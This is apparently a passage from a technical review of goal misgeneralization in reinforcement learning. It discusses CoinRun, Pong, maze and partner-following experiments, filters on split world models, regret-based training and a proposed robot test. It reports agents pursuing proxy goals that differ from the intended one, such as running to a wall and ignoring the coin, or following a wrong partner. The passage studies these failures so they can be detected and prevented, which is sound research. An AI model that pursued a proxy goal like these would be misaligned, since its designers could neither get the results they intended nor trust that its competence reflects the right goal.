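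In one of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes, a mouse should reach a piece of cheese, which lies on a dish in most training levels, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. Removing the dish from the mouse's observations would rule out this proxy, though this is an inference because they didn't test it. In another maze, the cheese is usually in the top left corner, and the proxy goal is to reach that corner. A filter can't easily remove this proxy, because the mouse needs to know its own position and the layout of the maze to reach the cheese.

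"Go to the desk" is a proxy goal, like going to the corner. The robot needs a map of the office, and that map includes the desk, so dropping the person from the state removes the intended goal but leaves the proxy.

The case for dropping variables is strongest when there are many irrelevant ones and few training environments. Suppose a robot trains in ten homes, and the feature it should respond to has one of two values in each home, at random. The robot also sees 1,000 irrelevant features that vary in the same way, independently of one another. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the intended feature in all ten homes, so on average about one of them does. More episodes in the same ten homes wouldn't distinguish it from the intended feature. Dropping 900 of the irrelevant features would reduce the expected number of matching features to about 0.1.

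When Liu and colleagues retrained policies on RoboDesk, adding the block that contains the screen's greenness lowered the return. This result also supports dropping the variable, at least in familiar conditions where the button works. The agent would need that block if the button broke.

However, a filter that learns from the training data can't tell the bag from the person. The robot controls neither, so a controllability filter drops both. The bag and the person are always together, so they predict reward equally well. A reward filter may keep both or only one, because the second adds no information once the model has stored the first. If it kept the bag and dropped the person, the bag's position would predict reward perfectly throughout training, as the button did in RoboDesk. Wang and colleagues' preference for the smallest sufficient input doesn't determine which one to keep, since either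 position alone is sufficient in these recordings.

The designers have to use their knowledge of the intended goal to decide which variables to keep, because the recordings don't contain that information. If they keep the bag unnecessarily, the policy can still learn the right goal from episodes in which the person puts it down, without any change to its input. If they drop the person, the policy can't learn to find the person from those episodes until the designers change the filter. When in doubt, it is therefore safer to keep a variable that the goal might depend on, and to collect episodes in which it varies independently of everything else the policy sees.

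## Testing the learned goal when the situation changes

If a bag and its owner always appear together in recordings, the recordings can't show which one a robot has learned to look for. A tester can find out by putting them in different rooms. In general, the tester picks a variable that coincided with the intended goal throughout training, separates it from that goal, and watches the trained agent without letting it learn further. The tester has to check both whether the agent is still competent and which goal it pursues.

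Researchers have run such tests on ordinary reinforcement learning agents, mostly in simple games. In two of the cases below, the agent relied on another player that it could see all along.

### Telling a wrong goal from a lost skill

Langosco and colleagues used paths across a 20-by-20 grid to check that their formal definition separates a wrong goal from lost competence. They generated the paths by rule, without any learning. Some paths led straight to the square where the goal had been during training, although the goal had moved. Others wandered at random from an unfamiliar starting point.

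They then calculated the probability of each path under two explanations, first that the walker was heading for some square, and second that it only reacted to the neighbouring cell. For the path to the old goal, the negative log-probabilities were 14.1 and 30, so the path was about eight million times as probable under the first explanation. For the wandering path they were 72 and 69, which slightly favours the second.

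This calculation requires a list of every goal the agent might have, which is impractical in a large environment. The game experiments use simpler evidence, such as whether the agent still avoids obstacles and how often it would reach the target by accident.

### Moving the coin in CoinRun

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then put the coin in a random accessible place. The agents still got through the levels, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

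The success rate can hide this failure, because an agent often runs into the coin on its way. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The difference is 8 percent of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, and it may come from the standard agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

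Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and a network with memory. Their agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, so it was evidently not steering towards the coin. Langosco and colleagues found a slightly weaker effect, as their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that ignored it would have.

Either of two proxy goals, moving right or reaching the wall, could explain why the agent runs. To tell them apart, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. The critic gave its highest values just before the wall. Across 950 images, its values did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible.

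So the actor and the critic had learned different proxies, and neither was the coin. In an agent trained inside a world model, the actor learns from a critic and a reward predictor, but we can't reliably infer the actor's goal from either network without watching what the agent does.

### Following a partner that is wrong

In the experiment with coloured spheres, the agent followed a bot that visited them in the wrong order. Shah and colleagues used an agent that other researchers had built to learn from demonstrations, not to fail. During training, the expert bot sometimes disappeared partway through an episode, so the agent also had to remember the order. The agent received no reward for following the bot, but an additional loss trained it to predict the bot's relative position.

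For the test, the researchers kept the partner present throughout and replaced the expert with a bot that moved randomly or one that always went to a wrong sphere. They ran each pairing in 100 random worlds with five spheres.

The agent could see the penalties it was collecting, but it presumably got little practice responding to them in training, because following an expert rarely leads to penalties.

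The partner is more than a distractor, because the correct order is hidden and an expert's path is excellent evidence about it. If every order of the five spheres is equally likely, an agent that remembers each wrong guess but has no partner would make 5 wrong visits on average: 2 before finding the first sphere, then 1.5, 1 and 0.5 for the next three. A good policy would follow the partner until the first penalty and then explore, so its input must include the partner.

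### Watching the opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, the agent moves a paddle up and down to return a ball past its opponent. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that agents could score well without attending much to the ball. The game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a small delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 99.6 percent. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle a more dependable cue.

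The researchers noticed the problem in an agent whose decisions they could read as a tree of simple rules. The rules compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. In the original game, this agent averaged 17.2 and standard image-based agents averaged 16.4. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, both kinds of agent dropped to the level of random play, which scores about −20.7.

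Delfosse and colleagues call this goal misalignment, but hiding the opponent doesn't fully establish it. An agent that relies on the opponent's paddle to locate the ball can no longer do so when the paddle disappears, which could count as a loss of competence. Their other variant, in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball, is a better test. If the ball approaches at the top of the screen and the opponent has stopped at the bottom, the direction in which the agent moves its paddle shows whether it is tracking the ball or the opponent.

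Stopping the opponent doesn't make Pong harder for people. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), human players averaged −15.19 in ordinary Pong and −12.2 in this variant. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so the variant may not be easier either, but greater difficulty can't explain an agent's failure there.

*Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) argues that dividing the image into objects doesn't solve the problem, because the ball and the paddle remain correlated. It proposes COMET, a tool that extracts a causal model from the internal states of a simulated game. Such a model could represent that the ball's motion, not the opponent's paddle, determines where the agent must be. A policy would still have to use that fact, because Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that a causal model can support many goals.

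### What the two filters would have kept

None of these agents used a split world model, so the following table is an inference from how the filters work, assuming each works exactly as defined.

| Experiment | Controllability filter | Reward filter |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Keeps the runner's own position, drops the coin | Keeps the coin, the end wall or both |
| Partner | Drops the partner and the spheres | Keeps the spheres and the partner |
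| Pong, with IFactor's meaning of "controllable" | Keeps the agent's paddle, drops the ball and the opponent | Keeps the ball, the opponent or both |
| Pong, with the meaning in Denoised MDPs | Keeps both paddles and the ball | Keeps the ball, the opponent or both |

In CoinRun, a controllability filter would rule out the intended goal, as in the delivery example. A reward filter might also rule it out, because the wall and the coin predict reward equally well unless some training levels separate them.

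Keeping only the parts of the state that the agent can control removes the partner bot, which serves as the proxy, but also removes the spheres the agent needs to do the task properly. Keeping the parts relevant to reward preserves everything the agent needs, along with the bot it mistakenly follows.

Pong is the most awkward case for both of the criteria in Denoised MDPs, controllability and relevance to reward. The agent's shots move the ball and the opponent follows it, so the opponent is not autonomous. The opponent's position also affects the reward, because it determines whether a shot gets past. The opponent therefore belongs in the policy's input by either criterion. But the positions of the ball and the opponent are nearly interchangeable, and if a reward filter kept only one of them, it could easily lose the flickering ball.

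In all three games, neither filter would have reliably removed the proxy while keeping what the intended goal requires. In the partner and Pong experiments, the proxy depended on the other agent, so keeping that agent in the input made the wrong goal possible.

### Varying the training levels

The most direct remedy is to include training levels where the coincidence doesn't hold. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often in the test, and larger shares helped further. Shah and colleagues instead varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

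Other tasks needed more variation. In a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, the mouse learned to go to the corner. Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, and the mouse kept using the corner as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large.

The variation missing from training may also be hard to recognise. Shah and colleagues trained agents in a small grid world where apples earn a reward, monsters chase the agent and shields destroy monsters. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was sensible. When the episodes lasted 200 steps, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters early and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, even though they could see that no monsters were left. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved correctly because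 they had experienced the period after the monsters were gone.

Changing the situation sometimes can't show whether an agent learned the right goal, because the designers haven't decided what the goal is. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to reach a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. A filter that removes colour would make it choose the line, but the training data can't show whether the intended goal depended on colour or shape.

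The suggested fix for the partner experiment is to train with a wider range of bots. Shah and colleagues caution that designers can't anticipate everything that stayed fixed in training. Their hypothetical example is a scheduling assistant that learned to book restaurants before the pandemic and keeps booking them afterwards, even though it has also learned that its user would prefer a video call.

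Another approach learns from the changed situations. ACE, the method in *CoinRun*, continues to train on levels where the coins have been moved, without receiving any reward information there. Designers don't have to label the new levels, but they still have to obtain them.

### Training on the levels with the highest regret

Designers can use regret-based training, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues study, instead of choosing the variation by hand. This training searches for high-regret levels, so it should find those that expose a proxy even if nobody has identified it in advance.

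Their theorem makes this precise. For a policy $\pi$ and a level $\theta$, let $G(\pi;\theta)$ be the regret. The training objective is

$$\min_\pi \max_\theta G(\pi;\theta)$$

A policy that sees the whole situation can in principle have zero regret in every level. If training finds a policy whose regret is at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, its return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible for any mixture of those levels, including a mixture in which the proxy always fails. Ordinary training on a fixed mixture does not guarantee this.

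Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two practical approximations. One keeps a store of high-regret levels and trains on them repeatedly, drawing new candidates from the ordinary training levels. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to stored levels. In the maze where the cheese is usually in the corner, ordinary training needed about 10 percent of levels to have the cheese elsewhere in order to succeed. Every regret-based method succeeded with 1 percent, and some with less.

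These methods can amplify only the levels they find. If no training level separates the cheese from the corner, the first method has no such level to store. ACCEL could still succeed, but only when its random changes could move the cheese.

The search also depends on a good estimate of regret. A practical estimator subtracts the agent's current average return in a level from its highest return there so far. Suppose a level has three chests, each worth a reward of 1, and an agent that hoards keys has always opened exactly one. The estimated regret is 0, although the true regret is 2 if we ignore discounting. In the task with keys and chests, ACCEL with this kind of estimator did worse than ordinary training. When given the exact best return for each level, ACCEL resisted the proxy in all three tasks at every nonzero share tested, down to 1 level in 100,000.

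The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the unusual levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention world models as a way to generate a wide range of training situations, but in a world model the reward comes from a learned predictor. If the model has seen coins only at the end of a level, its predictor may reward the agent for reaching the wall. An agent that runs to the wall would then have no regret inside the model, and the search would not detect the problem. A model that has dropped the coin can't generate a level with a moved coin. This is an inference, but it suggests that the search should run in the real environment or a trusted simulator as well as in the split model under test.

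### Concepts that people can inspect

The rule-based agent that exposed the problem in Pong uses a detector to turn each image into a list of objects with properties such as position. Fixed formulas then compute relations between the objects, such as distance and speed. A small network learns to choose actions from these numbers and is then converted into a decision tree. Delfosse and colleagues report that such agents did at least as well as image-based ones in nine Atari games.

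Because the inputs have names, the researchers could delete the opponent from the list and retrain. The new agent scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, about the same as before, and could also play against an invisible opponent. It had learned to return the ball at steep angles, which are difficult to catch wherever the opponent is. Here dropping an uncontrollable variable that affects the reward removed the proxy at no visible cost. (The researchers removed other inputs too, such as colours, but the opponent is the one that matters to the invisible-opponent test.)

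In a separate experiment, Delfosse and colleagues left the opponent in the input and gave agents an additional reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball. They observed that agents trained this way didn't rely on the opponent either. This approach is more useful than deletion for a robot near people, because its designers can't delete pedestrians from its input.

Common methods for explaining image-based agents would not have revealed the fault. Maps of the pixels that influenced the agent's choice highlighted both paddles and the ball, as would be expected if the agent were playing sensibly. Such maps show that an object affects the agent's choice, but not how.

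Inspectable concepts also have limits. Delfosse and colleagues used an almost perfect detector that reads objects from the game's memory. When they simulated a detector that missed 5 percent of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels, neural versions of the agents still learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo. The list of objects can't describe the layout of a maze, however, and someone still has to read the rules and recognise that one of them is wrong. The latent parts of a split world model are harder to inspect than these objects and rules because each part usually covers many variables.

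### The missing test of split world models

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to test a split world model for goal misgeneralization. The closest work differs in what it changes or what it measures. Jha and colleagues changed the background and checked which parts of CausalDreamer responded. *AnyGoal* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether world models can predict the results of behaviour directed at new goals. The models had difficulty even when the training data covered the relevant states and actions separately. Because the benchmark tests prediction, a model could pass it while the policy trained inside it pursues a proxy goal.

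An earlier paper, *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024), adds learned masks to a Dreamer-style model and includes CoinRun among its environments. But its agent trains for up to 250,000 steps in CoinRun to detect that the environment has changed, so the paper addresses how well an agent adapts after a change rather than which goal it pursues before adapting.

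The experiment would be fairly easy to build. A simulated robot has to bring a parcel to a recipient who moves around. In training, a guide always walks to the recipient, but in the test the guide walks somewhere else. The robot influences neither of them. Researchers would train policies on the whole latent state, on the output of each filter, and on an input with only the guide removed. They would repeat this with the guide going elsewhere in 0, 1 and 10 percent of the training episodes.

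Before watching the robot, they would move the recipient in a copy of the scene and check whether the policy's input changes. The combination of the two results identifies the fault:

| Does the policy's input register the recipient? | What the robot does in the test | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Follows the guide | The filter has ruled out the intended goal |
| Yes | Follows the guide | The policy has learned the proxy although it could have learned the intended goal |
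| Yes | Goes to the recipient | The policy has learned the intended goal, at least for this change |
| Yes or no | Wanders or gets stuck | The robot has lost competence, so the test says little about its goal |

As in CoinRun, the researchers would need a baseline for how often the robot meets the recipient by chance, which they could measure by making the recipient invisible. If the simulated people react to the robot, the researchers should also record whether it succeeds by making others move out of its way.

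If the robot follows the guide, the researchers could freeze the world model and retrain only the policy on episodes where the guide and the recipient go to different places. This should correct the goal only if the policy's input contains information about the recipient.
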